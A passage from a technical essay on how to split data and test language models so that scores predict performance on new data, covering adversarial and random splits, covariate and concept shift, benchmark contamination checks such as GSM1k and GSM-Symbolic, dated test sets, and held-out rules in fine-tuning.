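|---|---|---|---|
| All seven | 0.031 | 0.015 | 0.013 |
| Without the two BERT tasks | 0.005 | 0.009 | 0.004 |
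| Without translation quality either | 0.002 | 0.006 | 0.005 |

On the last four tasks, random splits predicted performance on new data most accurately. Four tasks are very few, and nearly all of the adversarial splits' error on them comes from emoji prediction, but the ranking of the splits clearly depends on a couple of results. Adversarial splits gave closer estimates than random splits on five of the seven tasks, which would happen by chance about 23% of the time if the two were equally good. The evidence that random splits overestimate performance is much stronger than the evidence that adversarial splits are more accurate.

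The two BERT tasks may also have had the most unusual new samples. Søgaard and colleagues describe all their new samples as coming from the same domain as the training data. For tagging, they checked this with a simple classifier, which distinguished the new sample from the development data 69% of the time, not much more than the 64% for the original test data. They give no such figures for the books. Project Gutenberg's books are mostly old and out of copyright, while the Toronto Book Corpus consists largely of recent self-published novels.

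For headlines, emojis and news, the new sample was the latest part of the same dataset, and random splits were off by only 0.03 to 0.06. But time did matter in a separate experiment, where headline models trained on 1999–2003 scored 20.8 on headlines from 2004, by a measure of shared word pairs, while models trained on 1994–1998 scored 16.1. Copying the input scored 11.0. One change over time was that newspapers increasingly wrote "US" instead of "U.S." A split by date might have given the best forecast for these three new samples, but the comparison didn't include one.

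### Word segmentation in 19 languages

*The Effect of Data Partitioning Strategy on Model Generalizability*, by Zoey Liu and Bonnie Dorr, reached nearly the opposite conclusion. For each language, they set aside 10% to 50% of the words as a new sample, drawing some samples at random and choosing others to be as different as possible from the remaining words. They then divided the remaining words into training and evaluation sets, either at random or adversarially, and trained four models to split words into their meaningful parts.

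In the table, the first number in each pair is the average F1 on the split's evaluation set, and the second is the F1 of the same models on the new sample.

| Model | Random split, random new sample | Adversarial split, random new sample | Random split, adversarial new sample | Adversarial split, adversarial new sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional random field | 0.80 → 0.80 | 0.76 → 0.79 | 0.80 → 0.65 | 0.67 → 0.59 |
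| Small Transformer | 0.68 → 0.68 | 0.59 → 0.67 | 0.69 → 0.52 | 0.55 → 0.46 |
| LSTM | 0.67 → 0.67 | 0.62 → 0.65 | 0.66 → 0.52 | 0.55 → 0.45 |
| Transformer | 0.56 → 0.56 | 0.48 → 0.54 | 0.55 → 0.41 | 0.44 → 0.37 |

The perfect match in the first column was almost inevitable, because the random evaluation set and the random new sample are drawn from the same words. Their scores differ only by chance, and these differences average out over many draws. The match confirms the undisputed point that random splits predict performance well when new data resembles the existing data.

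The adversarial new samples are a better test. Random splits overestimated the score on these samples by 0.15 on average, and adversarial splits by 0.09. Adversarial splits overestimated it even though they had an advantage, since the same method chose both the new sample and the evaluation set. A likely reason is that the most unusual words were already in the new sample, which left less unusual ones for the evaluation set.

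Liu and Dorr prefer random splits partly because models trained on them did better on new data, by up to 0.02 on random samples and by 0.04 to 0.07 on adversarial ones. This advantage comes from training and has little to do with forecasting. After measuring performance, a tester can retrain the model on all the data, including the unusual words that an adversarial split held out.

They don't extend their conclusions to other tasks, and they acknowledge that all the data for each language came from a single domain. Their experiment therefore doesn't include a change like the one from one collection of books to another.

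### Speakers the software has not heard

Liu, Spence and Prud'hommeaux (2022), in *Investigating data partitioning strategies for crosslinguistic low-resource ASR evaluation*, compared ways of splitting speech recognition data. Developers of speech recognition systems usually test on speakers absent from the training data. With few speakers, the result may depend heavily on who is in the test set, so the researchers held out each speaker in turn, or each recording session where that was impossible.

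The table gives word error rates, the number of wrong, missing or extra words per 100 words of the correct transcript. Lower is better. The last column gives results for a test on the transcripts to which a language model assigned the lowest probability.

| Dataset | Speaker or session held out, mean | Highest minus lowest | Random, mean | Adversarial, mean | Improbable transcripts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
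| Fongbe | 32.6 | 54.7 | 32.0 | 39.7 | 53.3 |
| Wolof | 28.9 | 19.7 | 28.4 | 25.7 | 42.6 |
| Swahili | 26.3 | 17.6 | 25.8 | 25.6 | 46.0 |
| Iban | 16.9 | 12.7 | 14.4 | 13.1 | 27.0 |
| Endangered language, checked transcripts | 55.7 | 31.8 | 55.3 | 55.1 | 53.6 |
| Endangered language, rough transcripts | 51.7 | 25.3 | 52.9 | 51.4 | 50.8 |

Each held-out speaker or session can serve as a small new sample, since the study has no separate one. Scores on random splits were within about 1.2 points of the held-out average on every dataset except Iban. For the three languages with held-out speakers, the software adjusted the recordings to each speaker's voice, which may be why training on a speaker's other recordings helped so little.

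Liu and colleagues recommend random splits for small speech datasets because scores vary less across them. On Fongbe, the standard deviation was 1.1 points across random splits and 13.0 across speakers. However, the smaller figure only shows how precisely the tester knows the average. Someone building software for one new Fongbe speaker needs the larger figure, because that speaker's error rate could easily be 20% or 45%.

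The adversarial splits were easier than random splits on five of the six datasets. They maximised the distance between the words in the transcripts, which apparently did little to make the recordings harder to recognise. Improbable transcripts raised error rates sharply in four of the five languages, which makes sense because the software uses a language model to help choose between possible transcriptions.

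### Matching the split to the change

These results are compatible if the best split is the one whose test set differs from its training set in the same way, and by about as much, as the future data will. Random splits work well when the future data are new words from the same word list. When the data come from a different source, random splits are too easy, and adversarial splits can be too easy or too hard.

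*From Word Sequences to Behavioral Sequences* (Ganesan, Varadarajan and colleagues, 2026) compares three splits using one model and one dataset. The model uses transcripts of daily video diaries to predict the severity of the speaker's post-traumatic stress symptoms that day, on a scale from 1 to 5. The comparison uses diaries from 20 people, and each split has 1,008 training and 421 test transcripts. The baseline always predicts the average severity in the training data.

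| Test data | Model's average error | Baseline's average error |
|---|---|---|
| Random diaries | 0.520 | 0.660 |
| New people | 0.757 | 0.619 |
| Later days, same people | 0.455 | 0.598 |

A clinic that relied on the random split would expect the model to beat the baseline comfortably. On new patients it would do worse than the baseline. On later diaries from existing patients, the random split was slightly too pessimistic, although those days may simply have been easier to predict, since the baseline improved too. (The test of new people probably covered only about six of them, so 0.757 is a rough figure.)

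Even with the right split, a score can mislead if it combines two abilities, such as telling people apart and tracking changes in each person. In a larger sample from the same data, Ganesan and colleagues found a correlation of 0.66 between predicted and actual severity on later days. The correlation was 0.96 between people's predicted and actual averages, but only 0.30 across each person's own days. The model had mostly learned who tended to have severe symptoms, which is of little use to a doctor who wants to know when a patient is getting worse.

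More direct evidence for holding out whole sources comes from outside language research. Leinonen, Wong and colleagues (2024), in *Empirical investigation of multi-source cross-validation in clinical ECG classification*, used 103,438 heart recordings from five sources. Ordinary cross-validation consistently overestimated how well classifiers would do on a new source, even when the training data came from several. Leaving out one source at a time gave estimates that had almost no bias but varied more.

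Removing overlap between training and test data doesn't by itself show that a split better predicts performance on new data. Babl, Hennen and colleagues (2025), in *Random Splitting Negatively Impacts NER Evaluation*, found that named entity recognisers scored 2–10% higher on names seen in training than on unseen names. They propose a split that almost eliminates shared names. As with seen and novel posts, how well scores on this split predict performance on future documents depends on how often those documents repeat names from the training data.

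### Predicting a ranking

A split that predicts scores poorly can still predict rankings well. On Liu and Dorr's adversarial new samples, random splits predicted scores less accurately than adversarial splits, but their rankings matched those on the new samples 78.67% of the time, compared with 75.79% for adversarial splits. On randomly drawn new samples, the rankings matched 91.47% of the time for random splits and 90.26% for adversarial splits.

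These differences are small. Each percentage covers 2,850 comparisons, so the gap of 1.21 points is about 34 comparisons. A gap that size could arise by chance even if the comparisons were all independent, and they overlap heavily. The larger gap is more convincing, but neither gives a strong reason to choose one kind of split over the other.

The ranking of two models can also reverse between random splits and new data. Søgaard and colleagues tested their tagger with and without a layer that helps it choose a consistent sequence of tags. Removing the layer lowered error reduction from 0.962 to 0.952 on random splits but raised it from 0.927 to 0.930 on the new sample, and the increase was statistically significant. One pair of taggers isn't enough to estimate how often such reversals happen.

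Two newer studies have conflicting results. *SHELF* (2026) tests embedding models, which turn texts into lists of numbers, on synthetic library-catalogue data. In its first comparison, the models' ranking on this data correlated at 0.877 and 0.777 with their rankings on two collections of real records and books. With a larger set of 24 models, results on the two real collections correlated at 0.958 with each other.

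Boglioni and colleagues found much less consistency. They fine-tuned the 30-billion-parameter OPT and the 32-billion-parameter OLMo2 on 128 sentence pairs from SNLI. On SciTail, which is based on science questions, OPT scored 76.8% and OLMo2 scored 60.7%. On PAWS, where the two sentences in a pair share most of their words, OPT scored 49.7%, about the same as guessing, and OLMo2 scored 69.6%.

Rankings may disagree partly because some models have had more training on a task than others. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) compared model rankings on two sets of maths problems, GSM8K and MathQA. The two rankings agreed much more closely when every model was first trained on the task with the same kind of reinforcement learning.

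When accuracies on old and new data move together, a tester can forecast scores on the new data. *Predicting the Performance of Foundation Models via Agreement-on-the-Line* (2024) describes how, on many benchmarks, models' out-of-distribution accuracies lie close to a straight line when plotted against their in-distribution accuracies. Finding that line normally requires labels for the new data, but the rates at which pairs of models give the same answer tend to follow the same line and can be measured without labels.

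Suppose one pair of abuse classifiers agrees on 94% of old posts and 88% of new ones, and another pair agrees on 90% and 80%. The line through these points is

new = 2 × old − 100

so a classifier with 90% accuracy on old posts should have about 80% on new ones. Two points always fit a line, so a real forecast needs many more pairs. The method also fails where accuracies don't follow a line, as on the question-answering dataset SearchQA. In such cases the agreement rates shouldn't follow one either, which gives the tester some warning.

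### Do the results refute covariate shift?

Søgaard and colleagues draw a further conclusion, that their results invalidate the covariate shift assumption. If only the mix of texts changes, and not their correct labels, a tester can forecast the new score by reweighting the old test items:

R_new(f) = E_old[w(X) ℓ(f(X), Y)], with w(x) = p_new(x) / p_old(x)

*Model Transferability With Responsive Decision Subjects* (2021) calls the derivation a classic trick. The new error is an average over p_new(x) p(y|x). Since p(y|x) hasn't changed, multiplying each old item's error by w(x) turns the old average into the new one.

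For example, suppose 80% of the old posts are short, and the classifier labels 95% of the short posts and 70% of the long ones correctly. Its accuracy on the old posts is 90%. If half of next year's posts will be long, each short post gets a weight of 0.5/0.8 = 0.625 and each long post gets 0.5/0.2 = 2.5. The forecast accuracy is 0.8 × 0.625 × 95% + 0.2 × 2.5 × 70% = 82.5%.

Søgaard and colleagues reason that if new data were only a reweighting of the old, an adversarial split, which makes the test data as different as possible from the training data, should be at least as hard as any new sample. On four tasks, the new sample was harder. They conclude that reweighting the old data can't work.

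But their adversarial splits were not the hardest possible. They approximately maximise the distance between training and test texts, which doesn't necessarily make the test texts difficult. Length splits were harder for BERT on both of its tasks. When the researchers used German–English translations as another new sample for translation quality, the error was slightly lower on the adversarial split (0.626) than on the predefined one (0.630). There could therefore be a way to reweight the old data that makes it harder.

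The swapped-word task, which has the largest gap, is also a poor example of changing labels. A program creates each label by swapping two words in a sentence or leaving them alone. The researchers prepared both collections of books in the same way, so an identical sentence would almost always get the same label in both. BERT more probably struggled because the sentences were unfamiliar, which is still covariate shift.

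Reweighting can fail even then, because it needs old examples of every kind of text in the new data. If the old posts include no parenting slang, p_old(x) is zero for posts that use it, and no weight can make up for their absence. The results do support the narrower claim that testers can't rely on reweighting or re-splitting one dataset to predict performance on another.

Changed labels are a plausible cause for other tasks. Søgaard and colleagues say that differences between annotators could explain the tagging result. *Learning Neural Models for Natural Language Processing* (2021) calls a change in p(y|x) concept shift, the same change that Hupkes and colleagues call label shift. *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (2023) offers a way to measure it, by comparing the model's errors on the kinds of input that both datasets contain:

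R_new − R_old = [S_old − R_old] + [S_new − S_old] + [R_new − S_new]

S_old and S_new are the error rates on those shared inputs, measured against the labels in the old and new data. The middle bracket measures the effect of concept shift, and the other two measure the effect of a changed mix of inputs. For the abuse classifier, the tester could compare errors on similar threats from the gaming and parenting forums. A large middle bracket would mean that the parenting forum needs its own labels.

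*Explaining Concept Shift with Interpretable Feature Attribution* (2025) cites earlier work that found concept shift to be the main cause of lost performance in a wide range of examples. If this is also true for text, Søgaard and colleagues may be right to distrust the covariate shift assumption, although their own experiment doesn't refute it.

### Hate speech on one day of Twitter

Nobody appears to have published a rerun of the seven-task comparison on recent language models. The closest evidence for the abuse classifier is *HateDay* (Tonneau, Liu and colleagues, 2024). *HateDay* randomly sampled 20,000 tweets for each of eight languages and four English-speaking countries from all the tweets posted on 21 September 2022, and three people labelled each sampled tweet. It then tested existing hate speech detectors and two 8-billion-parameter language models, Llama 3.1 and Aya 23.

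The systems' average precision was 9.4% on these tweets, compared with 40% on academic datasets. Average precision summarises the share of flagged posts that are really hateful as a system flags more posts. The most optimistic figure, 87.2%, came from HateCheck, a set of test cases that researchers designed to target known difficulties in detecting hate speech.

Much of this drop may be due to how rare hate speech was in the tweets. Only 0.7% of them were hateful, and average precision depends on how common hate speech is. For example, a detector might catch 80% of hateful posts and wrongly flag 2% of the others. If 30% of posts are hateful, 94% of the posts it flags will be hateful, but if only 0.7% are, that share falls to 22%. Random guessing would give an average precision of about 0.7% on the tweets, so 9.4% is well above chance.

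A tester could separate the two effects by reweighting an academic dataset so that hateful posts make up 0.7% of the total, then recalculating. Any remaining gap would come from other differences, and Tonneau and colleagues found some that probably matter. Tweets that were offensive but not hateful made up 32.3% of the 50 highest-scoring tweets in an average sample. The targets of hate also differed from those in academic datasets. For instance, up to 66% of the hate speech in German targeted political groups.

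Rankings on the academic datasets only partly matched rankings on the tweets. For each language, the researchers report results for Llama 3.1, Aya 23, the best open-source detector and Perspective, a widely used commercial tool. The system that scored highest on the academic datasets also scored highest on the tweets in four of the eight languages.

A random sample from the website would avoid the need to choose a split, but it would have to be large. If abuse were as rare there as hate speech was on Twitter, 1,000 random posts would contain about seven abusive ones, too few to estimate what share of the abuse the classifier misses.

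## Testing models whose training data is unknown

If the website uses a large pretrained model, a fresh sample of posts also ensures that the model hasn't already learned from the test data, because the posts were written after it was trained. Splitting an old dataset in a new way doesn't ensure this.

Suppose the 10,000 labelled posts have been online for years, and 40% of them were in the model's pretraining text. Any random test set of 1,000 will contain about 400 posts that the model has already processed, and so will a reshuffled one. A biased split has the same weakness, because the tester can keep the longest posts out of the fine-tuning data but can't remove them from the pretraining text. Pretraining exposure can matter a lot, as T5's drop in performance on COGS with made-up words showed.

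The tester therefore controls only the test side of the split, and needs test items that the model is unlikely to have met.

### What contamination checks can establish

Contamination is the presence of test examples in a model's training text. It differs from leakage within a dataset because the copies are outside the dataset, often on web pages that its builders have never seen. A page may contain only a test question, the question with its answer, or a reworded version of both, and these don't all help a model equally.

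A developer can search the training text for benchmark questions. *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (Zhang, Da and colleagues, 2024) describes two common precautions. One removes training text that shares too many word sequences with a benchmark, and the other removes text whose numerical representation is too similar to the benchmark's. A match proves that the text was in the training data, but not that the model remembers it or scored higher because of it. Finding no match is weaker evidence still, because a translated or reworded copy may share few word sequences with the original.

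Outsiders usually can't search the training text, but for some models they can measure the probability the model assigns to each test question. Zhang and colleagues did this for GSM8K, a public set of grade-school maths problems. Models that assigned higher probabilities to the GSM8K test problems tended to lose more accuracy on newly written ones. The squared rank correlation was 0.36, so the probabilities accounted for about a third of the variation in the models' ranks by accuracy loss. This suggests that some models had partly memorised the test. It doesn't show that any particular model had, because a model might assign the problems high probabilities just from training on many similar ones.

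### Newly written problems

The newly written problems in that comparison are GSM1k, a set of 1,205 that Zhang and colleagues commissioned to match GSM8K. GSM1k applies the idea behind the new ImageNet test set to language models and, as with that test set, a fall in accuracy may come from harder problems.

Zhang and colleagues had annotators read three GSM8K problems that needed a given number of steps and write a new one needing the same number, without help from a language model. Other annotators then solved each problem without seeing the intended answer, and the researchers dropped any problem where the two answers differed. This and a general audit reduced 2,108 problems to 1,375. The researchers discarded another 170 so that the answers would be about as large as those in GSM8K, since models make more mistakes with large numbers.

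They then checked the match in three ways:

- Annotators tried to pick the one GSM1k problem out of five, and succeeded 21.83% of the time in 1,205 attempts. Guessing would give 20%, and a difference this small could easily be chance.
- Fourteen people solved an average of 4.36 GSM1k problems in 15 minutes, compared with 4.07 from GSM8K, so the new problems may be slightly easier.
- GPT-2 and GPT-NeoX-20B, two models that GSM8K could not have contaminated, did about equally well on both sets. This is the least useful check, because both models are so weak at arithmetic that they would score low on any such test.

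The worst models did 8% worse on GSM1k than on GSM8K. Drops were common in the Phi and Mistral families, while the leading models of the time, including GPT, Claude and Gemini, showed little or none. With sets of this size, the margin of error on the difference is about three points for a model with 80% accuracy, so the largest drops are real, but a drop of one or two points could be due to chance.

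The drops could have causes other than contamination. GSM8K also has a public training set of 7,473 problems, which developers may use freely. A model trained on them, or on imitations of them, could become unusually good at GSM8K's kind of problem without training on any test questions. The comparison measures the combined effect of this training and contamination.

A model whose score drops may also still do more than recite. Phi-2 lost 6% but solved over half of the new problems. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the strongest models showed no drop because they had learned to reason well enough that memorised answers made no difference. Mistral Large was the only Mistral model without a drop, and they argue that a company would be unlikely to clean the training data of only its largest model. This inference is reasonable but rests on one model.

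By June 2024 the best models scored above 95% on GSM8K, so a drop would be hard to detect. A new set of equivalent problems would now have to be modelled on a harder benchmark.

### New numbers in old problems

Writing 1,205 problems by hand is expensive, but a program can produce any number of new problems by changing the names and numbers in old ones. In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) turned 100 GSM8K test problems into templates and generated 50 versions of each. They tested 25 models on the resulting 50 test sets of 100 problems each.

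Most models did better on the original 100 problems than on the typical generated set. Scores also varied between generated sets, by more than 12 points for Gemma2-9B and about 15 for Phi-3.5-mini. Mirzadeh and colleagues suspected contamination and suggested that the models were matching patterns from their training data rather than reasoning.

The variation by itself is weak evidence for this. If a model has an 80% chance of solving each such problem, its score on 100 problems has a standard deviation of four points. The best and worst of 50 such scores will be about 18 points apart on average, more than the gaps Mirzadeh and colleagues found. The variation does show that failures depended partly on the numbers, because a model that always failed on the same 20 templates would have scored 80% on every set.

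The drop from the original problems is better evidence, but Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, found it much less general than it looked. They retested 20 of the models with this equation:

log odds of a correct answer = β₀ + β₁v + uₜ

Here v is 0 for an original problem and 1 for a generated one. All versions of a problem share a template t, whose difficulty is uₜ. If β₁ is negative, the generated versions are harder for the model. Only 8 of the 20 models showed a statistically significant change.

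The generated problems also contained larger numbers than the originals, although Mirzadeh and colleagues had tried to keep the ranges close. Długosz and colleagues measured the size of the numbers in each problem by adding up the base-10 logarithms of its whole numbers. A problem with the numbers 6, 40 and 24 gets 3.8, and one with 16, 140 and 124 gets 5.4. When they added this measure to the equation, half of the remaining changes were no longer significant. A model that gets 140 × 16 wrong is weak at arithmetic, which is a different fault from having memorised the original problem.

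They also tried four other prompt formats on the eight models, including two that asked for a short computer program instead of a worked answer. For five of the models, the change was not significant with any of these four formats.

None of this shows that the other 12 models were unaffected, because a test with only 100 templates could miss a drop of a few points. But the agreement among the 25 models in the original study is also weaker evidence than it seems, because they all answered the same 100 original problems. If those problems happened to have easy numbers, nearly every model would do worse on the new versions.

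In a second test, Mirzadeh and colleagues added a clause that sounds relevant but doesn't affect the answer, and accuracy fell by up to 65%. Długosz and colleagues didn't retest this. Both papers cover models from 2024 or earlier, and even among these, GPT-4o's drop in accuracy on the ordinary generated versions was negligible.

Zhang and colleagues point out a more basic limit, that generated variants cover only a tiny part of the possible problems. A model that has learned the solution to one template may solve all 50 versions of it but not a new kind of problem.

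### Questions dated after training ended

A third approach is to use questions that didn't exist when the model's training ended. *LiveCodeBench* (Jain, Han and colleagues, 2024), the best-known example, collects programming problems from contest websites along with their publication dates, so a tester can score a model only on problems published after its training cut-off. Jain and colleagues found that DeepSeek's coding models did markedly worse on LeetCode problems published after August 2023, around when their training data ended. *LiveCodeBench Pro* (2025) applies the same approach to problems from harder contests and groups them by difficulty.

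Difficulty matters here because contests may get harder over time, and then scores will fall after any date. A second model with a later cut-off provides a control. Suppose the training data of model A ends in December 2024 and that of model B in December 2025, and both label forum posts from each year:

| Model | 2024 posts | 2025 posts | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, trained on text up to 2024 | 90% | 80% | −10 |
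| B, trained on text up to 2025 | 92% | 90% | −2 |

If harder posts in 2025 explained the whole drop, both models' scores should have fallen by about the same amount. Model A lost ten points and model B lost only two, so about eight points of model A's drop probably come from not having trained on text from 2025. This assumes that harder posts would lower both models' scores equally, which is more plausible for models of similar strength.

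Those eight points still have two possible explanations. Model B may have seen the test posts themselves, which would be contamination, or it may just have learned the slang of 2025 from other pages, which is knowledge a website would want its classifier to have. The second explanation is less likely for programming problems, since the basic techniques change little in a year.

The cut-off date can be misleading too. Developers often continue training a model on newer data after pretraining, and a model that can search the web has no real cut-off. A new question may also be a reworked version of an old one, because people who write contest problems and exam questions reuse ideas.

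Dated questions also become less useful after a year or two, because new models will have trained on them. A score from 2024 therefore isn't comparable with one from 2026 unless the tester reruns the old models on the new questions. A private test set lasts longer. Scale AI's *Humanity's Last Exam (Preview)* describes one for very difficult academic questions, in which the builders withhold some questions and compare scores on them with scores on the public ones. But anyone who tests a company's model over the internet has to send the private questions to that company.

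### Being right every time

A model can pass a fresh test and still fail on a close variant of a question it answered correctly. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tests 18 current models for this with 544 questions that most people find easy, such as counting the mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them. The questions come in 136 families, each with a newly written question and three close variants.

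The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. When they had to be right consistently across repeated tries and variants, they averaged 85.8%, ranging from 80.5% to 92.4%. Weaker models were far less consistent, and one scored only 18.6% on this consistency measure. Faisal (2026), in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*, names GPT-6.2 Astra as the best. Given several tries, the top five could solve at least one question in every family, so they seldom lacked the ability altogether.

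A stricter rule lowers any score that isn't perfect, so the rule itself causes some of this drop. A model that is right 97% of the time, with errors scattered at random, would get four out of four right 88.5% of the time and 16 out of 16 right 61% of the time. The fall from about 97% to 86% therefore doesn't show that changes of wording confuse the models. Comparing single-try accuracy on the original questions and on the variants would test that.

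The way Kelly and colleagues chose the questions also affects the scores. They kept a question only if at least one of five models failed it at least once in four tries, or 20 tries in all. If every model gets a question right 98% of the time, the chance of keeping it is 1 − 0.98²⁰, or 33%. At 90%, the chance is 88%. The exam therefore contains far more questions that models sometimes get wrong than everyday use would, and its scores do not estimate how often a model fails on simple requests. The exam may also be hardest for the five models used for filtering, which included Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5.

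Visual perception errors accounted for 73% of wrong answers, and longer reasoning helped much less with visual perception than with text. Someone who plans to use a model only on text should look at scores on the text questions separately.

About a fifth of the questions in Humanity's First Exam are public, and the rest are private. Google's *We're launching Humanity's First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon* also invites people to submit everyday questions that current models still get wrong, to keep the exam up to date. That will keep it difficult, but if the questions change, scores from different versions won't be comparable.

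### Holding out rules in fine-tuning

Testers may not know what a model was pretrained on, but if they fine-tune it themselves, they know exactly what data they add. They can split that data in the usual way and test whether what the model learned in fine-tuning extends to the held-out cases.

The most widely discussed experiment of this kind is in *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (2025), where SFT stands for supervised fine-tuning and RL for reinforcement learning. Chu, Zhai and colleagues trained a model on a task with one rule and tested it with another. In a card game, the model had to reach 24 using the values of four cards. Jacks, queens and kings all counted as 10 in training, but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test. In a navigation task, the instructions used compass directions in training and "left" and "right" in the test. The table gives success rates (%) under the held-out rule for the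 text versions of both tasks.

| Task | Before this training | After supervised fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card game | 11.5 | 3.4 | 15.0 |
| Navigation | 80.8 | 1.3 | 91.8 |

The first column shows that in the navigation task the model could already follow "left" and "right" most of the time. Supervised training destroyed that ability, so the large gap between the two methods mainly reflects whether the model kept what it could already do, and much less how far it extended something new. In the card game, where there was more to learn, reinforcement learning added only 3.5 points.

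*Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* (2025) disputes the general conclusion. It attributes much of the failure to training examples that all used the same fixed instructions, which a model can learn to ignore. When the instructions varied during training, supervised fine-tuning also generalised well to new instructions. A fair comparison of two training methods must therefore give both the same variety of examples. Even then, a better score after reinforcement learning doesn't prove that the model has learned something new, since on compositional splits reinforcement learning mostly made the model more likely to give answers it could already produce.

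A held-out rule must also be one that a crude change in the model's behaviour would break. For example, Yuan and Vlachos (2026), in *Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models*, asked Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct whether one sentence follows from another or contradicts it. The model should recognise, for instance, that "Alice is married to Bob" rules out "Alice is married to Alice". It failed on all 4,957 contradictions. Steering, which adds a fixed list of numbers to the model's internal activations while it runs, raised accuracy on these contradictions to 100%.

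The apparent repair came mainly from the steering pushing the model towards the answer "contradiction". Applying the steering to sentences that did follow from each other reduced accuracy on those from 99.6% to 40.4%, with 298 false contradictions.

The original model answered "follows" almost every time, so it would have scored 99.6% without understanding any of the rules. Yuan and Vlachos nevertheless describe that score as competence that the steering damaged. The model could score so well this way because each type of rule had only one correct answer, just as each dataset of prompts was either all malicious or all harmless. If every type included both answers, neither the original model nor the steered one could have scored well by favouring one of them.

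### StrategyBench: subtasks, tasks and categories

*StrategyBench* (Tan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) holds out larger units than single rules. It uses 44 tasks, with 356 subtasks, from BIG-bench, the public collection whose creators tested models with unknown training data. In each test, one model reads a few solved examples and writes a general strategy, which a second model uses to answer new questions. The in-distribution test has new questions from subtasks used in training, while the out-of-distribution test has questions that differ from the training ones in source, format or the ability required.

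Supervised fine-tuning of the strategy writer improved the form of the strategies more than their usefulness. On the in-distribution test, the share of strategies in the required format rose from 6.7% to 62.1%. The second model also answered more consistently when asked the same question repeatedly. Its consistency rose from 59.6% to 70.1% on familiar subtasks, but only from 59.7% to 62.9% on the out-of-distribution test. The share of correct answers fell slightly.

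In *Cognitively Decoupled Meta-Induction for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (October 2026), Wang, Wang and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train a strategy writer on the same data. They also described three levels of held-out material and measured how much each differs from the training tasks. To measure the difference, they trained a small network on a model's scores on the training tasks and used it to forecast the scores on the held-out ones. R² is the share of the variation in scores that the forecasts explain, and the overlap column shows how similar the required abilities are, from 0 to 1.

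| Held out of training | Amount held out | R² of forecasts | Average forecast error (points) | Overlap in abilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions only | – | 0.91 | 3.1 | – |
| Subtasks | 28 | 0.68 | 6.2 | 0.74 |
| Tasks | 19 | 0.38 | 9.4 | 0.51 |
| Categories | 7 | 0.15 | 12.8 | 0.29 |

These figures show how hard it is to predict a score at each level, not how high the score is. A model could do very well on a held-out category and still be unpredictable there. The lower rows also rest on few cases, so an R² of 0.15 is a rough figure. (Tan and colleagues sort the tasks into only six categories, so the seven in the last row must come from some other grouping.)

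Wang and colleagues give accuracy for just two levels, in-distribution and out-of-distribution. The table shows it for the model Qwen3-4B, in percent.

| Training | How it answers | In-distribution | Out-of-distribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | from the examples | 29.3 | 53.3 |
| None | writes a strategy first | 30.0 | 38.3 |
| Reinforcement learning | from the examples | 41.3 | 55.6 |
| Reinforcement learning | writes a strategy first | 64.7 | 63.0 |

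In the last row, the out-of-distribution test was much easier to begin with, since the untrained model scored 24 points higher on it than on the in-distribution test when it answered from the examples. The gap of only 1.7 points is therefore not evidence of almost perfect generalisation. When two tests differ this much in difficulty, the usual generalisation gap is meaningless, and a better measure is how much training improved each score.

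How much of the improvement carried over depends on the untrained baseline. Training added 34.7 points in-distribution and 24.7 out-of-distribution compared with an untrained model that also writes a strategy first, so by this measure most of the improvement carried over. However, writing a strategy made the untrained model much worse on the out-of-distribution test, and the gain over its best untrained score there is only 9.7 points. Judging from the percentages, each test probably had about 300 questions, so the margin of error on that gain is roughly eight points.

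The best evidence of what the model itself learned comes from the rows where it answers directly from the examples. In those rows, training added 12 points in-distribution and 2.2 out-of-distribution, but the out-of-distribution gain is well within the margin of error. Wang and colleagues conclude that the benefit persists without a written strategy, but the numbers for this model are too close to support that.

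Researchers also need to check the split. Wang and colleagues compare strategies on five types of task that they call out-of-distribution, but their list of training tasks includes four of them, among them elementary maths and Boolean expressions, so high scores on those four do not show that a model generalises to new tasks. The list also includes several tasks, such as navigation and word sorting, from BBH, a set of difficult BIG-bench tasks that serves as an external test. Much of the rise on BBH from 35.6% to 82.2% may therefore come from tasks that were in the training list.

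Wang and colleagues also tried each stage of training alone. Out-of-distribution accuracy was 55.0% with reinforcement learning only and 40.0% with supervised fine-tuning only. This difference gives little support to Chu and colleagues, because the supervised stage was a short warm-up of a few hundred steps, intended to teach the format of a strategy rather than the tasks themselves.

### Does "out-of-distribution" still mean anything?

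All of StrategyBench comes from BIG-bench, which has been public for years. The fine-tuning data excludes the 28 held-out subtasks, but any of them may have been in Qwen3-4B's pretraining data. One view is that the term "out-of-distribution" has therefore lost its meaning for large models. If developers train on much of the public web, no public test is reliably outside the training distribution, and a tester who can't inspect the training text can't tell how far outside it any new test is.

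The opposing view is that the term was always relative to some training data, and a tester only needs to say which data. The GenBench taxonomy allows for this by recording where in the training process a shift occurs. Holding out compass directions or a BIG-bench subtask creates a real shift between fine-tuning and test, whatever the model saw in pretraining. Such a split supports claims about what the model learned from fine-tuning, but not the claim that it solved a kind of problem it had never encountered.

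Some researchers want to make that stronger claim, or deny it. Mirzadeh and colleagues define logical reasoning as taking logical steps towards a novel goal, so by their definition a test on familiar material can't demonstrate reasoning. Zhang and colleagues require only that the text of a problem is certainly new, and they count solving it as reasoning even if the model has trained on thousands of similar problems. The two groups disagree about how different a problem must be to count as new, and more test scores won't settle that.

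Wang and colleagues' forecasts offer a partial solution when the pretraining text is unavailable, because they measure novelty by the model's behaviour. If scores on known tasks predict a new score well, the new task is probably similar to the known ones in the ways that affect scores. But a poor forecast could mean either that the task is unlike anything in training, or that the model memorised its answers and so scored much higher than its other results would suggest.

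Most of this doesn't matter to the website's owner, who needs the classifier to handle next year's posts well, whether or not its pretraining covered millions of similar ones. But a researcher who claims that a model has generalised beyond its training data has to know what that data contained. This is possible with models such as OLMo2, whose developer publishes the pretraining text. Before making the claim, the researcher can search that text for the test items and for items that closely resemble them.

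## Checking and reporting a set of splits

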